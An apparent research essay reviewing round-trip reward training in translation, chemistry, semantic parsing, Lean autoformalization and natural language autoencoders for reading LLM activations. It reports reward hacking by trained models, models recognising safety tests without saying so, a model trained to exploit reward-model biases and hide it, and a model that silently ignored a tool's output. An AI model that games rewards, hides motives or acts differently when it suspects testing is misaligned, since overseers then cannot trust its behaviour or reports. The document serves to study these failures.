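NLLB uses the same parameters for both directions, so the forward direction could improve even if the round-trip reward trained only the backward one. The back-translation baseline is good evidence of this. Attia and Fikri trained it to produce the original English from the machine's translation, but its translations from English also improved, by about 3.0 points at both model sizes. The round-trip reward produced similar gains of 3.2 and 2.8 points. A gain in the forward direction therefore doesn't show that the reward trained that direction directly.

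This also makes back-translation's performance more impressive than it looks in the table. To improve translation into Wolof, back-translation would usually start from real Wolof text. The baseline had only English text, so it trained Wolof-to-English translation, but it still performed comparably when Attia and Fikri tested English-to-Wolof.

Training two copies of the model could show whether the gains in forward translation come from selecting better translations. One copy would be updated only on the translation out of English, and the other only on the translation back into English. If the second did as well as the first, selecting better translations would explain little of the gains.

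### Large language models

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) state more clearly in *Learning to Translate by Translating* what the reward applies to. Their training objective compares eight sampled translations of the same sentence, so it directly favors those that score well. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a general language model without instruction training, using GRPO with no KL penalty.

For a sentence $x$, a translation $y$ in the required format, and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the reward is

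$$R=1+\mathrm{COMETkiwi}(x,y)+\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat{x},x)-\mathrm{BLEU}(x,y)-m$$

COMETkiwi, like COMET-QE, estimates translation quality without a reference. The second BLEU term penalizes copying. The term $m$ is 0.5 if the translation mixes languages and 0 otherwise. A translation in the wrong format gets −3.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of this reward. The next table shows BLEU and xCOMET scores on two collections, WMT and FLORES. xCOMET is a learned measure that uses reference translations. WMT covers Chinese and English, and FLORES pairs each of those languages with six others.

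| Quality reward | WMT BLEU | WMT xCOMET | FLORES BLEU | FLORES xCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 10.22 | 52.18 | 10.34 | 54.10 |
| Round trip only | 6.54 | 45.78 | 4.69 | 37.47 |
| COMETkiwi only | 26.96 | 83.72 | 25.20 | 91.18 |
| Both | 30.71 | 81.87 | 27.08 | 89.95 |

When the round trip was its only quality reward, the model ended up worse than it began. It had learned to translate word for word, because such translations are easy to reverse. It rendered a Chinese complaint about customer service as "The following processing simply no word, basic are I said step". The Chinese expression for being speechless literally contains "no words", so translating "no word" back literally restores it. Shared errors of this kind also misled people who tested translation websites in the early 2000s, but here training produced the error. When Liu and colleagues also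 removed the penalties for copying and mixing languages, the model repeated the Chinese.

Nearly all the improvement came from COMETkiwi, with a modest contribution from the round trip. Adding the round trip raised BLEU by 3.8 and 1.9 points but lowered xCOMET by 1.9 and 1.2. Liu and colleagues explain that with COMETkiwi alone, the model wrote fluent translations that strayed from the source's wording, and that the round trip kept them closer to it. The full method relies on more human supervision than the phrase "solely monolingual data" suggests, because COMETkiwi was trained on people's ratings of translations.

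Round-trip training raised the starting model's average of BLEU and xCOMET from 31.2 to 56.3 on WMT and from 32.2 to 58.5 on FLORES, but general instruction training provides most of the same gain. The starting model had never learned to follow instructions, and the ordinary instruction-trained version, Qwen3-8B, scores 55.0 and 56.7 without round-trip training. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to Tower-Plus-9B, a model that already specialised in translation, the averages rose by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

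MT-R1-Zero, which trains by reinforcement learning on human reference translations, is a fairer comparison. Its averages are 56.3 and 58.6, almost identical to those of Liu and colleagues' method. Since COMETkiwi and xCOMET are related measures, xCOMET scores could be inflated for a model trained on COMETkiwi. Liu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT-5.1 grade the translations too, and its grades for the two methods were also close. For these well-resourced languages, a learned quality measure plus a round trip can evidently replace the reference translations.

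Liu and colleagues' work also supports the idea that training one direction improves the other. They trained a model only on translating out of English and Chinese, then tested it in the opposite directions, where it beat MT-R1-Zero by 4.1% and 2.8% in BLEU. They credit the reconstruction reward, but their stated objective uses that reward to update only the outward translation, so any benefit to the return direction must come through the shared parameters.

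A reward based on reconstruction alone ruined this model but not NLLB. One detail that could explain the difference is whether Attia and Fikri updated only the translation back into English. If so, training did not encourage NLLB to copy or to translate literally. Even if the reward did reach the forward translations, NLLB had the advantages of being a dedicated translation model that receives the target language as a special token and of being trained with a small KL penalty. She and colleagues likewise improved Seed-X, a specialised translation model, using only round-trip BLEU. A general model that can translate, paraphrase or repeat its input on request has many more ways to get a high reward.

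Liu and colleagues also tried their full reward on three languages that the base model barely knew, using only English text. BLEU rose from 0.17 to 5.04 for Khmer and from 0.46 to 5.30 for Georgian, but the translations were still very poor. For Sindhi it rose from 0.14 to 0.35, so the model still couldn't translate into Sindhi at all. Yet the Sindhi output scored 54.80 on xCOMET, higher than the Georgian output's 43.17. If COMETkiwi is as unreliable in Sindhi as the related xCOMET seems to be, the reward provided little useful signal for the language that most needed it.

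## What has it done where text is turned into a structure?

Molecules, sets of triples and formal theorems have strict notation rules, so a program can reject an output that breaks them. This filters out some of the nonsense that round-trip training produced in translation. But a well-formed structure can still be wrong, and in several of these experiments round-trip success rose much more than accuracy did.

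### Molecules and reactions

Kong and colleagues trained their two main models, ChemDFM and LlaSMol, on unlabelled inputs and tested them on held-out inputs. The table shows how often the round trip reproduced the original input exactly and how well the outputs matched reference answers. The second measure is exact match for reactions and BLEU on word pairs for descriptions of molecules.

| Forward map | Model | Inputs that return exactly | Match with reference answers |
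| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction prediction | ChemDFM | 54.7% → 82.1% | 55.9% → 60.1% |
| Reaction prediction | LlaSMol | 30.4% → 35.2% | 69.0% → 71.1% |
| Retrosynthesis | ChemDFM | 3.2% → 3.3% | 17.1% → 15.1% |
| Retrosynthesis | LlaSMol | 53.5% → 60.5% | 34.9% → 36.1% |
| Describing molecules | ChemDFM | 17.0% → 23.9% | 0.286 → 0.447 |
| Describing molecules | LlaSMol | 4.1% → 10.5% | 0.386 → 0.434 |

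In every row, the round trip recovered more inputs. (Kong and colleagues report relative gains for ChemDFM of 52% for reaction prediction and 43% for descriptions, but the figures in their table give 50% and 41%.) Accuracy usually rose too, but ChemDFM got worse at retrosynthesis, the task of proposing ingredients for a product. LlaSMol's result on that task is uncertain, because another table in the paper shows a fall from 35.2% to 34.4%.

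ChemDFM's results on reaction prediction are the most puzzling. The share of reactions that return rose by 27 points, while accuracy rose by only 4. Kong and colleagues measured the two on different collections of reactions, which may explain part of the gap, but a comparison within one collection raises a bigger doubt. If the model predicts the recorded product of a reaction, the return leg has to recover the recorded ingredients from that product, which is exactly the retrosynthesis test. ChemDFM passes that test 17.1% of the time, so correct predictions could account for only about 17 of the 82 reactions in every 100 that return after training. The other 65 would have to return through a product that is wrong, or at least written differently from the recorded one.

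This calculation assumes that both tests used the same reactions and settings, and that training on prediction didn't also improve the model's retrosynthesis. But even if its retrosynthesis accuracy were 31.1%, ChemDFM's score after fine-tuning on labelled retrosynthesis data, about half of all reactions would be returning through a wrong product. This may happen because the predicted product keeps pieces of the ingredients that the real reaction would remove, which the model can then copy on the return leg. Such a product can be a valid molecule and so pass the format gate. Counting the returning predictions that match the recorded product would show how many reactions return through a wrong one, but Kong and colleagues don't report that count. LlaSMol doesn't show this anomaly, since its reactions return slightly less often than it recovers ingredients from real products.

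ChemDFM's fall in retrosynthesis is harder to interpret because exact match counts workable alternatives to the reference ingredients as wrong. Structural similarity between the model's proposals and the reference ingredients rose slightly, from 0.650 to 0.671. But the share of products recovered in the round trip barely changed, so training didn't achieve even its own objective.

Descriptions improved the most. In one example, training made the description more specific, as it had with the triglyceride. The untrained model described the molecule only as a natural product found in a certain plant. After one round of training, it correctly named the molecule's carbon skeleton and located a hydroxy group and a double bond.

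The round trip accounted for only part of the improvement. Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned ChemDFM on its own descriptions without checking whether they could be turned back into the original molecules. This alone raised BLEU from 0.286 to 0.371, just over half of the gain from round-trip training. Fine-tuning only on descriptions that passed a round-trip filter raised it to 0.389. Unchecked descriptions written by the model itself can't teach it new chemistry, so the gain from them probably reflects a more consistent style or length. BLEU penalises outputs that are much shorter than the reference, as the plant description was.

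ChemDFM's exact-match rate for generating molecules from descriptions rose only from 54.6% to 55.3%, which is 23 more correct answers on a test set of about 3,300 molecules. LlaSMol's rose from 18.5% to 19.5%. The return step in this task is writing a description of the molecule, which both models do rather badly, so the resulting scores may not separate good molecules from bad ones very well.

Models that knew almost no chemistry learned little. Qwen3-8B, a general language model, got none of the retrosynthesis problems exactly right before or after training, and its reaction prediction score fell from 0.5% to 0.3%. Mol-Instructions, a chemistry model with modest ability, improved from 9.6% to 14.8% in reaction prediction.

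### How does it compare with a reward based on labels?

Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned ChemDFM on labelled pairs, then continued with two reinforcement learning runs. One rewarded outputs for resembling the reference answer, and the other combined that reward with the round-trip reward.

| Task | After fine-tuning | Labelled reward | Labelled and round-trip reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
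| Describing molecules (BLEU) | 0.385 | 0.418 | 0.492 |
| Molecule from description | 49.4% | 50.4% | 54.7% |
| Reaction prediction | 66.0% | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| Retrosynthesis | 31.1% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

Adding the round trip improved the results in every row of the table. However, the labelled reward is a weak baseline, since it barely improved the last three tasks. For molecules, the labelled reward was the sum of BLEU and three measures of structural similarity, with no bonus for exact matches, which are what the table counts.

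The second row is also less impressive than it looks. ChemDFM scored 54.6% on that task before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning lowered its score by five points and the combined reward only restored them. Fine-tuning may have hurt descriptions too, since the run without any labels reached 0.447, which is better than fine-tuning followed by the labelled reward. This probably reflects the fine-tuning, which adjusted only a small set of added parameters, more than the value of labels.

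Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RTMol*, also trained models to describe molecules, but with a reward based on *fingerprints*, lists of the structural features that a molecule contains. If $A$ and $B$ are the fingerprints of the original and the rebuilt molecule, their *Tanimoto similarity* is the number of shared features divided by the number that occur in either:

$$T=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

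Two molecules with ten features each, eight of them shared, have 12 distinct features between them, so they score 8/12, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues add up this score for three kinds of fingerprint and give one more point for an exact match, for a maximum of 4. A near miss that scored 0.67 on each fingerprint would get about 2 points, and an invalid molecule gets 0.

The step that describes molecules needs no labels, but the return step does. Chen and colleagues keep training it on reference descriptions paired with molecules, in parallel with the reinforcement learning, so that it remains a competent judge. Their results for ChemDFM therefore mix two kinds of training:

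| Test on 100 molecules | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecules that return from the model's own description | 19 | 28 |
| Molecules rebuilt from the reference description | 24 | 54 |

The second row measures the step that had labels, so it doesn't show what the round trip contributed. The first row depends on both steps, so a better return step could produce that gain even if the descriptions stayed the same. The "up to 47%" improvement reported by Chen and colleagues is nine more molecules out of 100, and the two other models they trained gained two molecules each. The trained ChemDFM recovered 54 molecules from reference descriptions but only 28 from its own, so its descriptions still left out a lot.

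Kong and colleagues ran their method and RTMol on ChemDFM and reported that theirs was faster, and comparable or better on every measure except one. But they tested the methods on generating molecules from descriptions, which isn't the task that RTMol learns without labels. Neither method made ChemDFM much better at generating molecules. On one measure of structural similarity, it scored 0.779 before training, 0.757 after RTMol and 0.781 after Kong and colleagues' method.

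### Triples and logical forms

Researchers used round trips to train systems for knowledge graphs well before they applied the method to chemistry, and those systems needed very different numbers of labels. CycleGT could start from unpaired texts and graphs, while the cycle training Wang and colleagues described in 2023 started from about 100 labelled examples. ReGen, a 2021 system that didn't use round trips, needed a label for every training example because it used reinforcement learning to raise scores such as BLEU, which compare each output with a reference answer.

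Crouse, Astudillo and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Learning of Latent Language Structure With Logical Offline Cycle Consistency*, came closest to the current recipe. Their method, LOCCO, trains a *semantic parser*, a model that turns sentences into triples or logical formulas. It works as follows:

1. Train the parser on labelled pairs, along with a second model that writes sentences from structures. Freeze the second model.
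2. Have the parser produce several structures for each unlabelled sentence.
3. Score each structure $y$ for the sentence $x$ by

$$V(y)=\log p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)+\log p(y)$$

4. Make high-scoring structures more likely, rescaling the scores and clipping the changes as GRPO does.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the improved parser.

The first term of the score is the round-trip likelihood that Kong and colleagues later used. Crouse and colleagues froze the sentence writer for a similar reason, to stop it from adapting to faulty structures. The parser produces all its structures for a full pass before training on them begins, so many machines can share the work.

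The second term, which is new, is a *prior*, an estimate of how plausible a structure is before we look at the sentence. LOCCO estimates it from counts. For triples, it counts how often each one occurs across the whole collection and multiplies the frequencies. If all structures were equally plausible, LOCCO would become an ordinary round-trip method. It would become ordinary self-training, in which a parser learns from its own outputs, if the sentence writer gave all structures the same score.

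The best policy under a KL penalty was proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)$. Crouse and colleagues start from an objective with an entropy term, which rewards the parser for spreading its probability over several structures. The best parser under that objective is proportional to $p(y)\,p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)$, so the prior takes the place of the reference model. By Bayes' rule, this would be the ideal answer if both factors were accurate. Crouse and colleagues dropped the entropy term because it made no difference in their tests. Without it, the objective alone would favour putting all the probability on the single highest-scoring structure.

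Multiplying frequencies makes a structure less plausible with every extra triple. Suppose that each triple in the clinic example accounts for one in 100,000 of all the triples counted. Adding the triple about children then lowers the log-prior by 11.5, but it raised the log-probability of the original sentence by only 4.4 in the earlier example, so the combined score would be higher without it. A triple containing a long or unusual name would be more likely to be kept, because the sentence writer could hardly produce that name without it. The labelled pairs in each pass also train the parser to produce complete structures.

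The counts can also reinforce mistakes. After the first round, they come largely from the parser's own output, so a relation it gets wrong the same way in thousands of sentences will look more plausible than one it rarely uses.

On WebNLG, LOCCO used 13,211 labelled pairs and 50,000 unlabelled sentences. It beat self-training by 2 points under equivalent conditions and the best earlier parser by 1.3 points. These are modest gains for a parser that had already learned from thousands of labels. The comparison with self-training measures the combined effect of the prior and the round trip.

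More recent work on triples and logical rules, such as that by Jing and colleagues and by Amrollahi and colleagues, often does not update the model's parameters.

### Formal mathematics

*Autoformalization* means translating mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean, in which a program can check proofs. In the experiments below, models translate only the statement of a problem and write the keyword `sorry` where the proof would go. The Lean compiler accepts any statement that is grammatical and refers only to things that Lean's library defines, so it can accept one that has nothing to do with the original problem.

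*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026), a Stanford course project, trained Qwen3.5-2B to translate problems into Lean, using about 75,000 problems paired with their Lean versions. Shebzukhov trained a second model to translate Lean back into English and froze it, then trained the first model further with GRPO on 7,700 more problems, without using their Lean versions. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original problem and its back-translation.

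The average similarity rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on held-out problems from the same collection, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. It isn't clear that anything else improved. The only other measure Shebzukhov reports is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the reference Lean statements. It worsened slightly, from 0.680 to 0.691. The similarity scores also come from the same frozen back-translator and embeddings that supplied the reward, so any quirk in them that the model learned to exploit would raise its evaluation scores too.

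The examples in the appendix reveal such a quirk. One problem asks for a proof of a formula for a sum of binomial coefficients. The model wrote the same Lean formula before and after reinforcement learning, and only the theorem's name changed:

| Problem | Name before | Name after | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binomial sum | `Nat.choose_sum` | `sum_of_binomial_coefficients` | 0.311 → 0.923 |
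| Squares | `prove` | `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k` | 0.718 → 1.000 |
| Compact sets | `prove` | `no_sequence_of_compact_sets_of_rational_numbers` | 0.205 → 0.832 |

With the old names, the back-translator copied the Lean code instead of translating it. The English names prompted it to write English, and for the problem about squares it repeated the original word for word. Shebzukhov calls that case reward hacking but presents the binomial sum as an example of the trained model writing noticeably better Lean. The compact sets problem comes from PutnamBench, which Shebzukhov considers the more trustworthy test, so the effect isn't limited to one collection.

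Shebzukhov picked the examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how much of the average gain comes from names. We could measure that by giving every theorem the same neutral name before translating it back. This would also improve the reward, since the model could no longer put a summary of the problem in the name.

A worse flaw in the measure is that a model that mostly fails to do the task can outscore one that attempts it. Shebzukhov trained Qwen3.5-9B on the labelled pairs only, and it averaged 0.585 on the held-out problems and 0.548 on PutnamBench, higher than the 2B model before reinforcement learning. But according to the appendix, the 9B model kept writing mathematical reasoning in English instead of Lean. The back-translator then continued discussing the same problem, so its English was similar to the original.

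Another PutnamBench example contains a shared error. The problem says that $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive integers with $a+c\le 1982$ and $\frac ab+\frac cd<1$, and asks for a proof that

$$1-\frac ab-\frac cd>\frac{1}{1983^3}$$

The trained model declared the four variables as natural numbers and copied the fractions. In Lean, however, division of natural numbers rounds down, so all three fractions equal 0 and the theorem reduces to $1>0$. The back-translator turned the divisions back into ordinary fractions and recovered the problem almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.988. The model had made the same mistake before reinforcement learning, when its similarity was 0.590, so training rewarded the mistake but did not cause it.

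The labelled data contain mistakes like this too. In one problem about right triangles, the reference statement should express that $\frac12ab$ is not the square of an integer, but every number in it has integer type. Lean therefore evaluates $\frac12$ as 0, so the statement becomes the false claim that 0 isn't a perfect square. Both directions were trained on this collection, so they could easily have learned the same misreading of fractions.

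### Adding a compiler and a judge

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, also trained models to write Lean without giving them the right answers, but instead of using back-translation, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, check directly whether the Lean statement is equivalent to the problem. The reward is 1 if the statement compiles and passes this check, and 0 otherwise. Before the check, a program removes comments from the Lean code because they could contain a copy of the problem.

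Huang and colleagues tested what happens when either check is missing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on ProofNet, a set of 371 university-level problems:

| Reward | Statements that compile | Statements the judge accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% |
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 35.58% | 57.14% |

Without the compiler, the model copied sentences from the problem into its answer. These kept the meaning but weren't Lean, and only one statement in 371 compiled. Without the judge, the model learned to give the same trivial answer every time. For a problem in complex analysis, it wrote a theorem called `realPartConstantImpliesConstant` whose entire content was `False`. A back-translator that relied on names, as Shebzukhov's did, might well have rebuilt much of the problem from that name. So a compiler alone would not fix a round-trip reward unless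 the names were also hidden.

Training with both checks worked well on little data. Huang and colleagues used the 859 problem statements in ProofNet and miniF2F, a set of school and competition problems. The share of ProofNet problems for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed both checks rose from 4.0% to 26.2%. The model was trained on these same problems, though without seeing their answers, so a fairer test is uproof, which Huang and colleagues extracted from textbooks. The model's pass rate on 1,000 uproof problems rose from 2.4% to 9.6%, compared with 7.5% after ordinary supervised training on 25,200 labelled pairs.

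We can see where the improvement came from by splitting the uproof results into two steps.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on uproof | Statements that compile | Share of those that the judge accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.7% | 65% |
| Supervised training | 20.4% | 37% |
| Compiler and judge as reward | 18.6% | 52% |

All of the gain over the untrained model came from writing Lean that compiles. Among the statements that compiled, the share that the judge accepted fell, perhaps because only the easiest problems compiled before training. This fits with Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's answers kept the meaning of a problem but used names that don't exist in Lean's library. A round trip can't correct such a mistake if the back-translator understands the invented name, but the compiler can because it checks names against the library. Compared with supervised training,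 the reward led to slightly fewer statements that compiled, but a larger share of those were faithful to the problem.

The judge also makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested judges on wrong statements that a language model made by altering correct ones. On ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 93.5% of these, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored most of the final results, rejected 79.7%. The smaller judge is risky when a model gets several attempts at a problem. If its errors were independent, its chance of rejecting eight wrong statements in a row would be $0.797^8$, or 16%, so Huang and colleagues send it just the first statement that compiles.

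Huang and colleagues also reviewed 100 compiled statements by hand from each of two models. For the model trained with their reward, people accepted 38.8% and the smaller judge accepted 50.4%, so at least 23% of the statements that the judge accepted were wrong by human standards. For RAutoformalizer, a model trained on 243,000 labelled pairs, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high for both models, and they conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking. Their result is much better supported than Shebzukhov's, because people also preferred the trained model's statements, and the judge that scored them wasn't the one that had provided the reward.

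Other results suggest that the choice of judge still matters. When Huang and colleagues used the smaller judge for training as well as for scoring, the result on uproof rose from 9.6% to 11.7%. The gain may reflect better Lean code, or the model may have learned to write what that judge scores highly. They also trained DeepSeek-Math-7B with the usual reward and compared it with RAutoformalizer on uproof. With the smaller judge, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 8.6% and RAutoformalizer 6.2%, but with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the gap narrowed to 5.4% against 5.1%.

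A compiler and a judge together might still miss the theorem that amounts to $1>0$. The compiler will accept it, and a judge that reads the divisions as ordinary fractions will make the same mistake as the back-translator. An automatic theorem prover could flag such errors with little compute. If it can prove a competition problem in one step, the formal statement probably doesn't match the problem.

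## Can it teach a model to describe its own internal states?

At each layer, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called an *activation*. The activation holds what the model has computed so far, but people can't read it or write down the correct English description of it. This task therefore has no labels, whereas in translation and chemistry labels exist but are expensive.

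Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the missing labels with a round trip that starts from an activation. They developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts. A *verbalizer*, the forward map, describes an activation $h$ in a text $z$. A *reconstructor*, the inverse map, turns the text back into an activation $\hat h(z)$. The reward is higher the closer the two activations are:

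$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted a phrase about "wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

### Training the two halves together

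The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation inside its prompt, where a word would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

Untrained copies don't work because the verbalizer has never had an activation in its prompt and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They show Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and ask which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude sees only the text, so its answer is a guess about the activation. The verbalizer then learns to write that guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guess. The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the descriptions.

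After the warm start, the two halves train together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning (GRPO, for the open models) favours those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by supervised learning, since the correct activation is known, so it keeps adapting to whatever the verbalizer writes. Kong and colleagues froze their inverse map to prevent such adaptation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead rely on the warm start and a KL penalty to keep the text readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

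They also took the logarithm of the reward, because a few activations in one model, Gemma-3-27B, were so large that their errors outweighed the rest. They now scale all activations to the same length, so the logarithm is no longer needed for this. In informal tests, dropping it slowed training but gave better writing at the same reconstruction quality.

They measure that quality by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

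$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Are the descriptions true?

The reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in several other ways.

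The first tests measured whether a reader could recover known facts from the descriptions. On five such tests, scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one text classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would do well on all five, so these tests are mainly useful for comparing stages of training.

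They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. These changes lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop didn't grow with training. This is good evidence against a code in the descriptions' phrasing or order, but it doesn't rule out one in their content. For example, if the verbalizer writes "James" whenever "Mike" appears in the original text, translating the description into French will preserve that code.

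Editing a description gives more direct evidence. In the couplet example, the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were strange. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers. This test is more convincing because the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

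Claims about the text can be checked against it. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about other details. Most false claims were at least related to the text's subject. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true.

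The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a false claim from a description hurt reconstruction less, on average, than deleting a true one. In other models the share rose. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and had a language model check each claim against the source text. A combined index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. This shows that reconstruction can improve while invention gets worse. It doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more invention, because any two quantities that climb during training will correlate, and Lek and colleagues leave that question open.

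One example came from a text saying that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the reconstructor can still infer from them that the text is about to reveal a person's real name, and two of the surnames resemble Grizzell.

Longer training can also remove useful information from the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. All their scores improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model was solving a mathematics problem or when a piece of prose was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions drop details that help reconstruction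 little in favor of details that help more.

### What the audits of Claude found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude models before release, mostly as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

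In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's output. A separate method that traces causes inside the network supported this.

The most important finding is that the descriptions can show signs that a model recognises a safety test, even when it doesn't say so. Such tests are less informative if the model then behaves differently. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports these signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. The share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had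 agreed to share.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those the model has when told it is being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. But in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA's descriptions contained fewer signs of suspicion than the model's own responses. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion often didn't mention it. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

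They also ran an auditing game, in which an automated auditor had to discover a model's hidden motive without seeing its training data. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. It was then trained to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

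The verbalizer in this game was a copy of the target, so it had also been exposed to the invented study. When a description named the study, the name could have come from the verbalizer's own memory instead of the activation. This matters a great deal for working out what the activation contained, though it hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads. One result suggests the activation did contribute. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward-model bias, and earlier work with another method hadn't found the concept in that layer either.

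### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction forces descriptions to be true, it should correct a verbalizer that starts out writing falsehoods. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. For the warm start, they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. They trained another NLA with the ordinary instructions for comparison. Both runs used 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration.

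Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and checked each claim against its text. The researchers call a claim "plausible" rather than "true" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows whether it is true of the activation.

| | Ordinary start | Implausible start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
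| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA nearly matched the first in reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also cites this result, noting that the two NLAs have similar reconstruction scores but a roughly tenfold difference in plausible claims. The plausibility of the ordinary NLA's claims fell by almost two thirds during training. Any truth in its final descriptions evidently came more from Claude's guesses than from the reward.

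Two further experiments show that training doesn't preserve everything in the warm start. In one, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it, but joint training removed it completely within 100 of about 780 rounds. In the other, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and words that are the same for every activation take up room without helping the reconstructor. Training can still keep a false statement that varies with the text, because it can help the reconstructor.

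The KL penalty probably helps preserve false descriptions, because a true description that the verbalizer almost never wrote after its warm start would need a much better reconstruction to outweigh the penalty. That is unlikely, because the reconstructor has learned to reconstruct from the false descriptions. When the warm start is good, the same effects favour true descriptions, which is presumably why Anthropic's recipe gives readable results at all.

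There are two possible explanations for why false descriptions reconstruct an activation so well, and they have different consequences. One is that the false claims form a code, like the swapped labels that a round trip can't detect. Claude's false claims were still related to the texts, so a reconstructor could learn which texts produce which false claims.

The other explanation is that a few true words account for nearly all of the reconstruction score. Even when told to make every statement false, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an NLA only on the last paragraph of each ordinary guess, the part about the final token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Using a different model, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached 0.64. An FVE of 0.68 therefore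 doesn't require much insight into what the model was doing. If this explanation is right, the false claims are mostly padding that the reward barely affects.

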